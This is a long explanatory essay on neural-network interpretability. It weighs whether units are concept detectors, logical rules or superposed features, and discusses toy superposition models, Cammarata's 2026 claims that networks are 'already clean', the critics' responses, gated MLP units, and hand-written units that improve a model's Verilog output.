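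Smith argues that the world may not divide into simple concepts. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and it's unclear whether "greyhound" is any simpler. A network that represents three colors and three shapes separately needs six directions. A researcher who looks for more might find nine, one for each combination of color and shape, and end up with a longer list of features but a worse account of the network. The problem is also mathematical, because a sparse autoencoder's features are not uniquely determined, even if it reproduces the activations perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that this makes it hard to say which features are the true ones.

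Smith also argues that some parts of a computation may not correspond to anything in the input. A loop in a program often has a counter that records how many times the loop has run. A network might have something similar, which would make sense only to someone who understood the procedure it belonged to. Even when a feature has an obvious label, its meaning may depend on where the network uses it. Smith had recently studied features that, in one circuit, seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. In the examples that activated them most, many of these features seemed to have a more specific role.

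Labeling a feature can also postpone explaining how the network computes it. A network with a feature for Arabic text still has to recognize Arabic somehow. It might detect only letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also use grammar, which would be much harder to explain.

Smith's last argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can know something tacitly, without any part that represents it. A chess program might always move its knights legally even though nothing inside it represents the rule for knights. The chess program AlphaZero searches through possible future moves. It may choose one move because of thousands of positions it examined, and the reasons for that choice may not be recorded anywhere.

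This argument is also a problem for the rule view. If a unit's behavior fits a formula that nothing in the network represents, the formula may be only an observer's summary. Smith compares the search for labeled features to an older approach to AI, in which programmers wrote rules by hand, and notes that it did not work well.

Some of Smith's critics might say that researchers do not need the strongest version of the hypothesis. A few weeks before the essay, Chris Olah had already given up part of it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah argued that a feature does not have to be a single direction, as long as features can be added and scaled like vectors. The days of the week, for example, might form one multidimensional feature, in which midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Most existing methods would need little change to handle such features.

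But Olah also expected the catalog to grow enormously. The 13 million features of one sparse autoencoder covered some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, while the underlying model also had information about individual coffee shops. Olah inferred that there were probably at least a hundred times as many features still to find. Smith objects that this assumes the model has a separate feature for everything it has learned. The model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features it uses for many other things.

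One reader of Smith's essay argued that existing experiments cannot distinguish a world where the strong hypothesis is false from one where it is true but many features are incomprehensible to people. Smith agreed that the hypothesis is hard to test by itself and thought researchers should try harder to find a test. Another reader argued that wherever a network makes a decision, it needs a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. That seems right for decisions based on a weighted sum, but the direction need not have a meaning anyone could name. Smith replied that the main reason to believe in such directions is that researchers keep finding them.

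So the many good detectors that researchers have found support the modest claim but not the claim of a complete catalog. A network can contain real curve detectors and also units that no label or formula adequately describes.

### Tests that could separate rules from detectors

Comparing description lengths can make the distinction more than verbal, if the length includes both a unit's description and a list of its exceptions. Naming one of 1,105 concepts takes about 10 bits. Each further concept takes about 12, because it also needs one of three connectives. Unit 102's formula therefore takes about 34 bits, and "vertical rails" would take about 10 if the dataset had that label.

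Any unit could have a short description if researchers were free to invent a word for it, so the count has to include the definitions of new words. "Vertical rails" would be worth adding if it shortened the descriptions of many units, but a word for cradles, buses and fire escapes probably would not be. Goodman's solution is similar, but it depends on how often people have used a word rather than how often the word is useful for describing the network.

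However, description length is a weak test on a large dataset. Going from one concept to ten adds about 105 bits to the formula. If the dataset has a million locations, listing an exception takes roughly 10 to 20 bits, so the longer formula shortens the total description once it removes about ten exceptions, which could easily happen because of a chance pattern in the photographs.

New cases are a better test if researchers choose ones that fit one description but not the other. Clear green water fits "water AND NOT blue" but not "muddy water". Suppose the training data in Smith's example of colored shapes had no green triangles. If the network represents color and shape separately, a green triangle should activate the directions for "green" and "triangle". A catalog of the combinations seen in training gives no prediction for this case.

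Someone could predict perfectly when a unit fires and still not know how the network uses it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the information a unit carries from its use. Baker and colleagues similarly separate states that carry information from states that a system uses, though they do not think one notion of representation suits every purpose.

How later layers use a unit matters especially for formulas joined by OR. A unit outputs one number, so a later layer that reads only unit 102 cannot distinguish a cradle from a bus. If later layers combine unit 102 with other units to separate cradles from buses, the network uses the distinction between items on the list. Otherwise, the list functions as a single feature, even if people have no word for it.

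The most direct way to test a formula with an exclusion is to intervene on the unit's inputs. If unit 483 really excludes blue water, some earlier activity should respond to blue and inhibit the unit. Blocking that activity without changing the signals for water should make the unit start firing on blue water. If it doesn't, "NOT blue" may describe which pictures make the unit fire, but it is not a step the unit carries out.

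## Units that respond to unrelated things: superposition, a rule, or one unnoticed concept

The best-known polysemantic unit is 4e:55, in a late layer of InceptionV1, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it fires for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. For years researchers treated it as proof that networks mix unrelated things. There are at least three ways to explain its responses.

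On the superposition account, the network stores "cat" and "car" as separate features, each spread over several units, and this unit is part of both. The features can share it even if cats and cars have no relevant similarity, because the two rarely appear in the same photograph and so the network seldom confuses them.

On the rule account, the unit computes "cat face OR car front" because some later decision treats the two the same way. For example, both might be evidence against the same class. The pairing is then useful even if they look nothing alike.

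On the shared-shape account, cat faces and car fronts contain the same shape, and the unit detects that shape. The unit seems polysemantic only because people sort pictures by object.

The accounts lead to different predictions:

| Test | Superposition | Rule | Shared shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the shape without a cat or car | little response | little response | strong response |
| Show a cat without the shape | response | response | little response |
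| Train again from a different random start | probably a different pairing | same pairing, if the decision needs it | some unit for the same shape |
| Trace the unit's effect on later layers | several units together separate cats from cars | later units treat cats and cars alike | later units use the shape for many objects |

None of these tests is decisive alone. If the unit fires for a third object, a defender of superposition can add a third feature, and a defender of the rule can add another OR condition. But each addition makes the account longer and less able to predict how the unit will respond to the next picture.

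### How a toy network produces superposition

The superposition account has one great advantage, which is that researchers can produce the effect on demand. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze a list of feature values, x, into a shorter list, h, and then recover the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with more important features counting for more.

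In one experiment, a network had only two numbers in which to store five features. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

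The pentagon works because of ReLU. Neighboring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying ReLU leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the reading for each is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. The same subtraction and ReLU then leave only feature 2, which isn't present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same mistake, using an example in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple".

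If each feature is present with probability p, the benefit of storing an extra one grows with p, while the serious errors, which occur only when two features are present at once, grow roughly with p². As features become rarer, the errors therefore shrink faster than the benefit. Without ReLU, the readings of 0.31 would remain even when only one feature is present, and the network would store only two features however rare they were.

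The two stored numbers in this experiment have no ReLU of their own, so they don't correspond directly to 4e:55. In other experiments, Elhage and colleagues also applied ReLU to the stored numbers. Units then tended to represent one feature each when features were common, and to become polysemantic as features became rarer.

These experiments show that ordinary training *can* produce superposition. They are weaker evidence about networks trained on photographs, because Elhage and colleagues mostly made the features independent of one another. The toy features have no resemblance like the one between cat faces and car fronts, so rarity is the only basis for pairing them.

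Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP units, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the stream needs compression far more. In GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, 307,200 MLP units all read from and write to a stream of only 1,600 numbers. Linsefors also points to a method for splitting a network's weights into working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are units. If Linsefors is right, a network could rely heavily on superposition and still have MLP units with one meaning each.

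### Rules spread over shared units

The superposition and rule explanations can both be true. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Micah Adler, Dan Alistarh and Nir Shavit describe feature channel coding, in which a network computes many Boolean rules at once on the same units. Each rule has its own "channel", a set of units that all receive positive weights from the rule's inputs. The channels overlap, so the units look polysemantic.

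A small example shows how this works. Take twelve inputs, A to L, and four units. Give each of six rules a different pair of units:

| Rule | Its units |
|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 and 2 |
| C AND D | 3 and 4 |
| E AND F | 1 and 3 |
| G AND H | 2 and 4 |
| I AND J | 1 and 4 |
| K AND L | 2 and 3 |

Each input adds 1 to both units in its pair. Each unit then subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of its inputs are present. If A and B are present, units 1 and 2 each output 1 and the others output 0. A later unit for "A AND B" adds the outputs of units 1 and 2 and fires if the total is above 1.5. No other rule uses both of those units, so no other rule's total exceeds 1.

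Four units therefore compute six rules without error as long as no more than two inputs are present. With three, the network can make mistakes. For example, A, E and G together raise units 1 and 2 to 1 each, so the network outputs "A AND B" although B is absent. Like the pentagon, the scheme depends on inputs being rare.

The network applies three rules in unit 1, which fires for A with B, for E with F and for I with J. The three pairs have nothing in common, so someone who studied this unit alone might call it polysemantic, but they would be wrong to conclude that the network isn't applying rules. Mu and Andreas's search could not build this unit's formula, "(A AND B) OR (E AND F) OR (I AND J)", because it adds one concept at a time. No rule belongs to a single unit, and "A AND B", for example, exists only in the combination of units 1 and 2.

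Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found codes of this kind in small networks trained in the ordinary way, and read the codes from the signs of the weights without looking at activations. Their networks computed only Boolean functions, so it is unclear how much of a large network works like this.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have a separate reason to expect mixing. In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analyzed recordings of 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in order and then had to either recognize the sequence or reproduce it. Many cells responded to particular combinations of picture and task, and these responses were not just the sum of the separate effects of picture and task.

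Exclusive-or shows the benefit of such cells, because no single unit can compute it from A and B alone. If a cell M fires only when A and B are both present, a later cell can compute A + B − 2M − 0.5, which is positive when exactly one of A and B is present and negative otherwise. The mixing has to be nonlinear, because a cell that only added A and B would give the later cell a sum it could already compute.

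More generally, nonlinear mixing increases the number of independent patterns across a group of cells, which neuroscientists call the group's dimensionality. With higher dimensionality, a simple weighted sum can draw more distinctions. Rigotti and colleagues found that dimensionality was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and dropped when they made mistakes, even though the pictures' identities could still be read from the cells. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the monkeys' performance depended on the mixing itself.

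Mixed selectivity is close to the opposite of superposition. Superposition packs many features into few units, which causes some confusion between them, while mixed selectivity uses extra units for combinations of features to make later decisions easier. Both can produce units that no single label fits. For a unit in superposition, A and B occurring together is an accident that causes errors, whereas M's function is to respond to that combination. Unit 4e:55 doesn't look much like M, since a cat face or a car front alone is enough to make it fire. Still, a unit with no good label isn't necessarily the result of having too few units for the features.

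### When units specialize

Two experiments from 2026 varied the conditions directly. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data in 25 clusters. A different quantity determined the right answer in each cluster. The networks received no cluster labels, so they had to learn both which cluster an input belonged to and which quantity mattered there.

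The researchers called a unit specialized if its weights lined up closely with one cluster's center and the quantity that mattered in that cluster. They then measured how much of the unit's activity, squared and averaged, came from its own cluster. The results depended strongly on the function that turns a unit's sums into its activation:

| Type of unit | Specialized, of active units | More than half of activity from own cluster, of specialized units |
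|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% |
| GELU (a smoother ReLU) | 78% | 46% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 44% | 96% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 58% | 72% |

Practically no units would count as specialized if their weights were randomly oriented, so the specialization is not due to chance. But specialized units did not always fire for only one cluster, probably because the quantity a unit measures also varies in the other 24 clusters, where it is irrelevant but can still make the unit fire. A gated unit multiplies two weighted sums, so one of them can keep the unit from firing outside its own cluster. Many current language models use SwiGLU gated units, which may partly explain why their units are easier to label than those of older models.

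The networks had 4,096 units for 25 clusters, so there was little need for clusters to share units. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether units specialize when they are plentiful than of what happens when they are scarce.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) studied both situations by training small language models on simple children's stories. In their main model, each MLP layer had 8,192 units, but only the eight with the highest activations could fire at any point in the text. They scored a unit by having a language model describe it from the passages where it fired most strongly, then use that description to sort 20 new passages by whether the unit fired. Guessing would score 0.5.

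The sparse model's units scored 0.866 on average. An ordinary model with the same number of units averaged 0.667, and one with fewer units but the same accuracy at predicting text averaged 0.605. Having more units helped somewhat, but forcing most of them to be inactive helped far more. The same language model wrote all the descriptions, so poor description tools can't be the whole reason the ordinary units scored badly.

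Korznikov and colleagues next trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense unit mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. This is good evidence that compression makes units share, but we can't tell from the number alone what they share. A mixture of 150 random units would be superposition, while 150 units for different animals would be closer to one broad "animal" unit.

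### Cammarata's reading: a V shape

Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and spread the idea that networks pack unrelated things together, withdrew that idea on October 15, 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, his deliberately informal essay for the AI company Goodfire, proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the best-known evidence for superposition was misread. It also proposes that researchers can study units directly, without first untangling them with a sparse autoencoder.

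One of its examples is the cat-and-car unit. In a passage that the blog thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes opening a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spending a few seconds wondering what one thing the unit might detect. A V shape seemed the obvious answer, because a cat's face narrows toward the chin and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

Other pictures support this. Head Topics reports that the unit also fires for pool-table corners and bullet-train noses, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it fires for fox faces but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool-table corners are the most useful evidence, because they have the shape but are not part of a cat or a car. The fox faces are less useful, since a cat detector might easily respond to a fox by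 mistake. The dobermann and the snail are weak evidence, because a unit for cats and cars should ignore them too.

Cammarata also reports more than a hundred other units in InceptionV1 that respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If this is right, the cat-and-car unit belongs to a family, as the curve detectors do. Packing features by rarity alone probably wouldn't produce a hundred units that all group objects by pose.

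The V-shape reading still has gaps. Cat legs were on the 2020 list, and it isn't obvious that they form a V. The reading was also made after looking at the pictures, and a person who studies a grid of images for long enough may find a common shape in almost anything. Drawings would be a stronger test, as they were for the curve detectors. Someone could vary the angle of a plain V, round off its point, and show cats in poses where the face doesn't taper. A revision to the essay on October 30 clarified that the unit does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. That is a weaker claim than "it is a V-shape unit", and it doesn't establish whether a bare V is enough to activate the unit.

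The same problem affects Mu and Andreas's finding that 31% of the image units they inspected were polysemantic, since their dataset had labels for objects and colors but not poses.

### The missing circuit and the retrained network

Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of units that mainly responded to dogs. He and Olah had thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog units so that later units could read it back out. But he found that no later unit reads that combination, and he knows of no other published candidate for this kind of storage and retrieval.

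This is a fair point about the evidence. Superposition is a claim about how a network stores information, and information that is stored but never used is hard to distinguish from a side effect. But the point doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere, which may be hard to find because it involves many small weights.

Cammarata tested this more directly by retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. He kept the network's size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He then judged 99 to 100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret. If the original units were hard to interpret because the network had too few of them, the retrained network's units should have been hard to interpret too.

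He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each unit. He reports that their units covered broader concepts instead. For example, one unit might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had several units for specific cars. This is probably the best evidence in the essay against superposition as a general explanation, though it relies on his own judgment of which units are interpretable. It also doesn't rule out superposition outside single units, where Linsefors expects to find it.

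### Offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A unit starts by detecting one pattern, then during training comes to detect related patterns, and then patterns related to those. His example is a language-model unit that detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the unit responded to unrelated things.

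He and his co-authors described a version of this idea in 2021, before he had watched units grow during training. He has since followed the least interpretable units he could find in retrained copies of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they also spread into neighboring territory.

Some units that seem to respond to unrelated things are responding to one concept that the observer hasn't noticed. One unit in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the web addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". He concludes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron."

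The risk in that attitude is that if every unexplained unit counts as one that nobody has explained *yet*, no unit can ever be evidence for superposition. Cammarata does list superposition as a possible cause, along with bad tools, bad explanations and poor learning, but the list doesn't specify when a researcher should stop looking for a link.

### What the audit measured

The essay's most quoted numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with downloadable weights. Cammarata and his colleagues counted poles, not units. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a unit's activation can go, and the gated units of current language models use both. They estimate that:

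- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2 to 4% are not yet understood

Counting poles is reasonable, because a unit's positive and negative activations push later layers in opposite directions. But it also makes the units look more specialized than counting whole units would. A unit that fires positively for chess and negatively for rainfall has two unrelated triggers, but it counts as two poles with one trigger each.

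In a long footnote, Cammarata explains that the figures depend on choices about what to count. One is how weak an activation to include. A unit for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines and other technology of the period. The same choice mattered for image units, about 85% of which La Rosa and colleagues judged polysemantic once they included weaker activations. Another choice is whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of units were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He would have preferred to give no overall figure, but included one because early readers wanted it.

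According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but objects that the essay defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Nobody disputes what makes the "do it yourself" unit fire, but the number of jobs it has depends on the definition. It has one job with offshoots under Cammarata's definition, and at least two under a stricter one, a letter pattern and a phrase about home repairs.

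The two sides may therefore agree about most units and still report very different percentages. Cammarata more or less accepts this, since he thinks the reason things share a unit matters much more than the count. If offshoots do grow from what a unit already detects, that would be an important finding even if only 50% of poles had "one job".

A person or an AI model asked to find a common theme might find one that isn't there. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a language model trained mainly for Tamil, tested for this. It had AI agents label 120 units in each of several models by reading the passages that activated each unit most strongly. The agents did not know which model a unit came from. Mixed in were 96 fake units, whose passages came from different random units. The agents found no function in any of the fakes, so they were not simply inventing themes. But these fakes were an easy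 case because their passages were a random assortment. A unit with two unrelated jobs would produce passages that fall into two neat groups, and a labeler could more easily stretch one description over both. Fakes made by combining passages from two real units would be a harder test.

### From 1.7% to 70%

Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL. He had worked on a 2023 OpenAI project that found only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 units interpretable. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 units have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports.

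The two figures describe the same network but measure different things. In the 2023 project *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each unit and then used it to predict the unit's activation at every word in a set of passages. The 1.7% are the units whose predicted and real activations had a correlation above 0.7, which means the description accounted for about half of the variation. The 70% are units that seemed, on inspection, to respond mainly to one thing.

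A unit can easily pass the newer test and fail the older one. If it fires just before the word "boat", someone who sees enough examples will notice, but a description based only on the preceding words will miss the pattern. Even with the right description, GPT-4 would have to predict how strongly the unit fires, and offshoots would lower the correlation further. Better tools have surely raised the number too, but we can't tell by how much from the two figures alone.

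With 500 random units, sampling error is only about 4 percentage points in either direction, so it is not what makes the comparison unfair. To make it fair, someone could write new descriptions of those units with current tools and score them by the 2023 method, or apply the 2026 judgment to the 2023 descriptions.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% cited in some reactions is even less meaningful, because the two figures also come from different networks and the second counts poles instead of units. The thezvi post, which is broadly favorable to the essay, explicitly says that the two are not comparable.

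Other critics thought the essay promised too much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the Stanford researcher Chris Potts called it little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems easier. This is a fair description of the audit, because the essay's headline numbers depend on judgments whose thresholds could be set differently. It is less fair to the retraining experiments, which changed one thing at a time and could have produced the opposite result.

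Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling a unit explains very little of how the network works. In GPT-2 XL, 307,200 labels would cover every MLP unit but leave unexplained nearly all of the roughly 980 million weights connecting those units to the residual stream. Nanda has a related worry about combinations of units. A unit for pointed objects might contribute to something harmful only when it fires together with another, equally harmless-looking unit, and neither label would show this.

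### Units with several modes

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to the essay, appeared on November 10. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which runs only some of its groups of MLP units for each word. Cammarata is a co-author of the paper.

They first tested how much the weak activations matter by ablating the weakest 92.2% of the model's activations in these groups each time it processed a text. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Weak activations looked more important in the image network that Oikarinen and Weng studied, but their total counted only the size of each change, not its direction. When researchers remove thousands of weak activations at once, many of the changes may cancel.

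Tigges and colleagues then asked what a unit does rather than what it means. For each unit, they traced which earlier units drive it and which later units use its output, and grouped the cases that used the same connections. They call each group a mode. Most units had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, and units with several modes had only a small number. One unit has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

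This definition partly answers Nanda's objection because it does not depend on whether a person finds two topics similar. The Colorado unit shows how unreliable that judgment can be, since someone could link Colorado to tornadoes either because tornadoes occur there or because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". The connections to other units leave less room for interpretation, although the researchers still have to choose how different two sets of connections must be to count as separate modes.

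They also tested written descriptions of units. A judge model given only a description could tell passages that make the unit fire from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, replacing an ablated unit's activations with simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way. Their agents also wrote text that made units fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

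The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "American states" would score nearly as well as "Colorado" if the other passages were about cookery or football. Strong firing is also rare. Suppose a unit fires strongly in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds. In 10,000 passages, the judge would say yes to 95 of the 100 where the unit fires strongly and to 495 of the rest, so only about one in six of its positive answers would be right. The repair test is more demanding, because a description that is too broad would put activations in the wrong places.

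Their conclusion is more modest than the essay's title. They accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a unit's important firings serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover.

Work from outside Goodfire suggests something similar. Transcoders are auxiliary networks, related to sparse autoencoders, that imitate an MLP layer using features that rarely fire. Researchers built them because they thought single units were too tangled to use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that in late layers, a substantial share of the active features were close copies of single units. Only these features had a stable match in the original layer. The rest varied more between training runs, so it is less clear whether they correspond to anything in the network. Transcoders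 were still better at recovering fine-grained concepts, which would be surprising if every concept had its own unit.

### Is a unit with offshoots a detector or a rule?

Cammarata's example, written as a formula, is "iy OR diy OR do it yourself". Since "diy" contains "iy", the formula shortens to "iy OR do it yourself". The shorter version is logically the same, but it omits "diy", which explains why the other two belong together, so a formula can correctly describe what a unit has come to respond to without showing why.

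The label "iy" is no better, because it makes every response to "do it yourself" an error. A broader label, such as "DIY and things like it", covers the cases but doesn't specify them. Also, two things that are each like a third may not be like each other. "Iy" resembles "diy", and "diy" means the same as "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common.

How later layers use the unit is better evidence than either description. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the unit pushes the model toward the word "John". An automated description of the unit, based on what activates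 it, doesn't mention John.

That unit fits the rule account well. Its triggers share no feature in the text, only the answer they call for. One could also call it a detector for "the answer is John", but "detector" would then refer to what the unit's firing leads to, and not only to a property of the input. Such units seem to be common on the output side. Shone and Dunlap found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a unit that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

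Other units look like rules of a different kind. Cammarata mentions one that tracks how vindicated someone feels when a cheap purchase outperforms the expensive option, and says that units for a feeling or social cue like this are among the most common his team has found. He counts this as one job, but describing it takes several conditions joined by AND: a purchase, a low price, a more expensive alternative, a better result and a feeling about it. If the unit needs all of these conditions to fire, it behaves like a rule, whatever we call it. If it also fires for any cheap purchase, the description is too narrow.

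Examining the "iy" unit's connections would help determine whether it responds to two things or one. If separate sets of earlier units activate it for "iy" and "do it yourself", and later units respond differently to the two, then the unit has two modes and an OR describes it accurately. If both triggers reach it through the same earlier units and have the same effect on later ones, then the unit represents a single concept that researchers still need to name.

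If Cammarata's explanation is right, offshoots should also be predictable before they appear in training, at least better than by chance. A researcher could describe a unit halfway through training and have a judge guess which of several new inputs it will respond to by the end, with inputs taken from other units as decoys. Under superposition, the judge should do no better than chance. Anyone could try this on the 35 small language models, ordinary and sparse, that Korznikov and colleagues have released with copies saved at every tenth of training. But all 35 started from the same random seed, so they can't show whether a unit would develop the same offshoots with a different seed.

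## Units in language models: conditions, actions and cooperation

Researchers can often describe both the text that makes a unit in a language model fire and the words that the unit makes more likely to come next. For the unit that makes Llama more likely to produce "John", the second description was more useful. The two kinds of description combine naturally into an instruction, such as "if the last word is 'an', favor words that start with a vowel".

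An instruction like this is not a rule in Mu and Andreas's sense, because their formulas join several concepts and this condition has only one. A supporter of the feature-detector view could call the unit a detector for "an" and treat the action as a fact about its output weights. Evidence from language models therefore favors the rule view only if the conditions are compound, or if describing the unit without its action misses something important about it.

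### Keys, values and gates

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed the if-then reading for standard MLP units. It calls a unit's input weights its key and its output weights its value. The better the input matches the key, the higher the activation. The unit then multiplies its value by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

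To test the "if" half of the rule, the researchers sampled 160 units from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each unit, graduate students read the 25 passages that activated it most and noted any pattern shared by at least three of them. Every unit had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. One unit in an early layer activated on passages ending in "substitutes", and one in a late layer activated on passages about television shows. Some of the patterns may be incidental, since a pattern had to appear in only three of the 25 passages. Still, the average suggests that many units activate when any one of several conditions is met.

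The "then" half held for fewer units. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next words, then compared its top word with the word that followed the unit's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, but they matched for up to 3.5% of units in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. One of the clearest examples is a unit that promotes "part" and fires on passages such as "owing in large". "Part" followed 92% of its 50 strongest triggers.

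A gated unit, which has two sets of input weights, adds this to the residual stream:

contribution = u · silu(g·x) · (p·x)

Here x is the list of numbers that the layer reads from the stream, and g, p and u are the unit's weights. The weighted sums g·x and p·x are single numbers. The function silu is a smooth version of ReLU, equal to z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative. So g determines when the unit is active, p determines what it measures when active, and u is what it writes to the stream.

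| g·x | p·x | u is multiplied by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2 | −0.03 | almost none |
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 | strong push along u |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 | strong push against u |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none |

A gated unit can therefore implement an instruction with two branches. When the gate is open, the unit pushes one way if the measurement is positive and the other way if it is negative, whereas a ReLU unit can only push one way.

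The multiplication also works somewhat like AND. If g·x and p·x are both 3, the multiplier is about 8.6. If g·x is 6 and p·x is 0, the multiplier is 0, although the two numbers also add up to 6. A detector for the single direction g + p would respond equally in both cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski nevertheless argue that one direction is a good approximation when a unit fires strongly, namely g + p for positive activations and p − g for negative ones. This is reasonable because the product of two numbers can only be large and positive if their sum is far from zero, but as in the example, the sum can also be large when the product is 0.

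In a trained unit, the choice of which set of input weights to call the condition may also be arbitrary. When g·x and p·x are both large and positive, silu would leave either one almost unchanged, so swapping g and p would barely change the unit's output.

### Units written by hand

The roles of the three vectors are clearest when someone chooses them deliberately. Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Kolpona*, wrote single units directly into Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with downloadable weights. They looked for habits that spoiled the model's answers in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and the AI model Claude proposed units to stop them, under the researchers' supervision. No training was involved. The recipe has a step for each vector:

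1. For g, average the layer's inputs at the places where the habit starts, subtract the average at ordinary places, and include a threshold that keeps the gate shut elsewhere.
2. For p, choose a signal that the model already computes, or a constant.
3. For u, calculate the shortest vector that moves the scores of certain next words by a set amount and leaves the scores of protected words unchanged.

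They overwrote units that were mostly inactive, compared the edited model with the original on new practice problems, and kept the edits that helped. These are four of them:

| Condition | Action | Result on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| after "output" in a list of ports | favor "reg" over "logic" | duplicate declarations fell from 27 to 3 |
| after the sign for a binary number | block the digits 2 to 9 | problems solved rose from 13.3% to 17.2% |
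| when stating what triggers a part of the circuit | follow the task's wording about resets | resets of the wrong kind fell from 52 to 21 of 128 |
| always | make "Wait" less likely | problems solved rose from 10.2% to 20.3% |

The unit for resets uses both branches of a gated unit. Its gate opens where the model must produce one of two continuations. The value of p·x depends on how the task describes the reset, and its sign determines which continuation the unit promotes.

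Sixteen hand-written units raised the model's score on the VerilogEval v2 test from 31.7% to 55.4%. They also raised its score on HumanEval+, a test of Python programming, from 84.8% to 91.5%, although the researchers had used only Verilog problems to build them. The units made no clear difference on two other tests, LiveCodeBench and ChipBench.

This shows that one unit can carry out a conditional instruction, but not that training produces such units. More than half of the gain on VerilogEval came from the first round of edits, which mainly stopped the model from reasoning in circles until it ran out of space. One unit that helped with this, the one for "Wait", has no condition.

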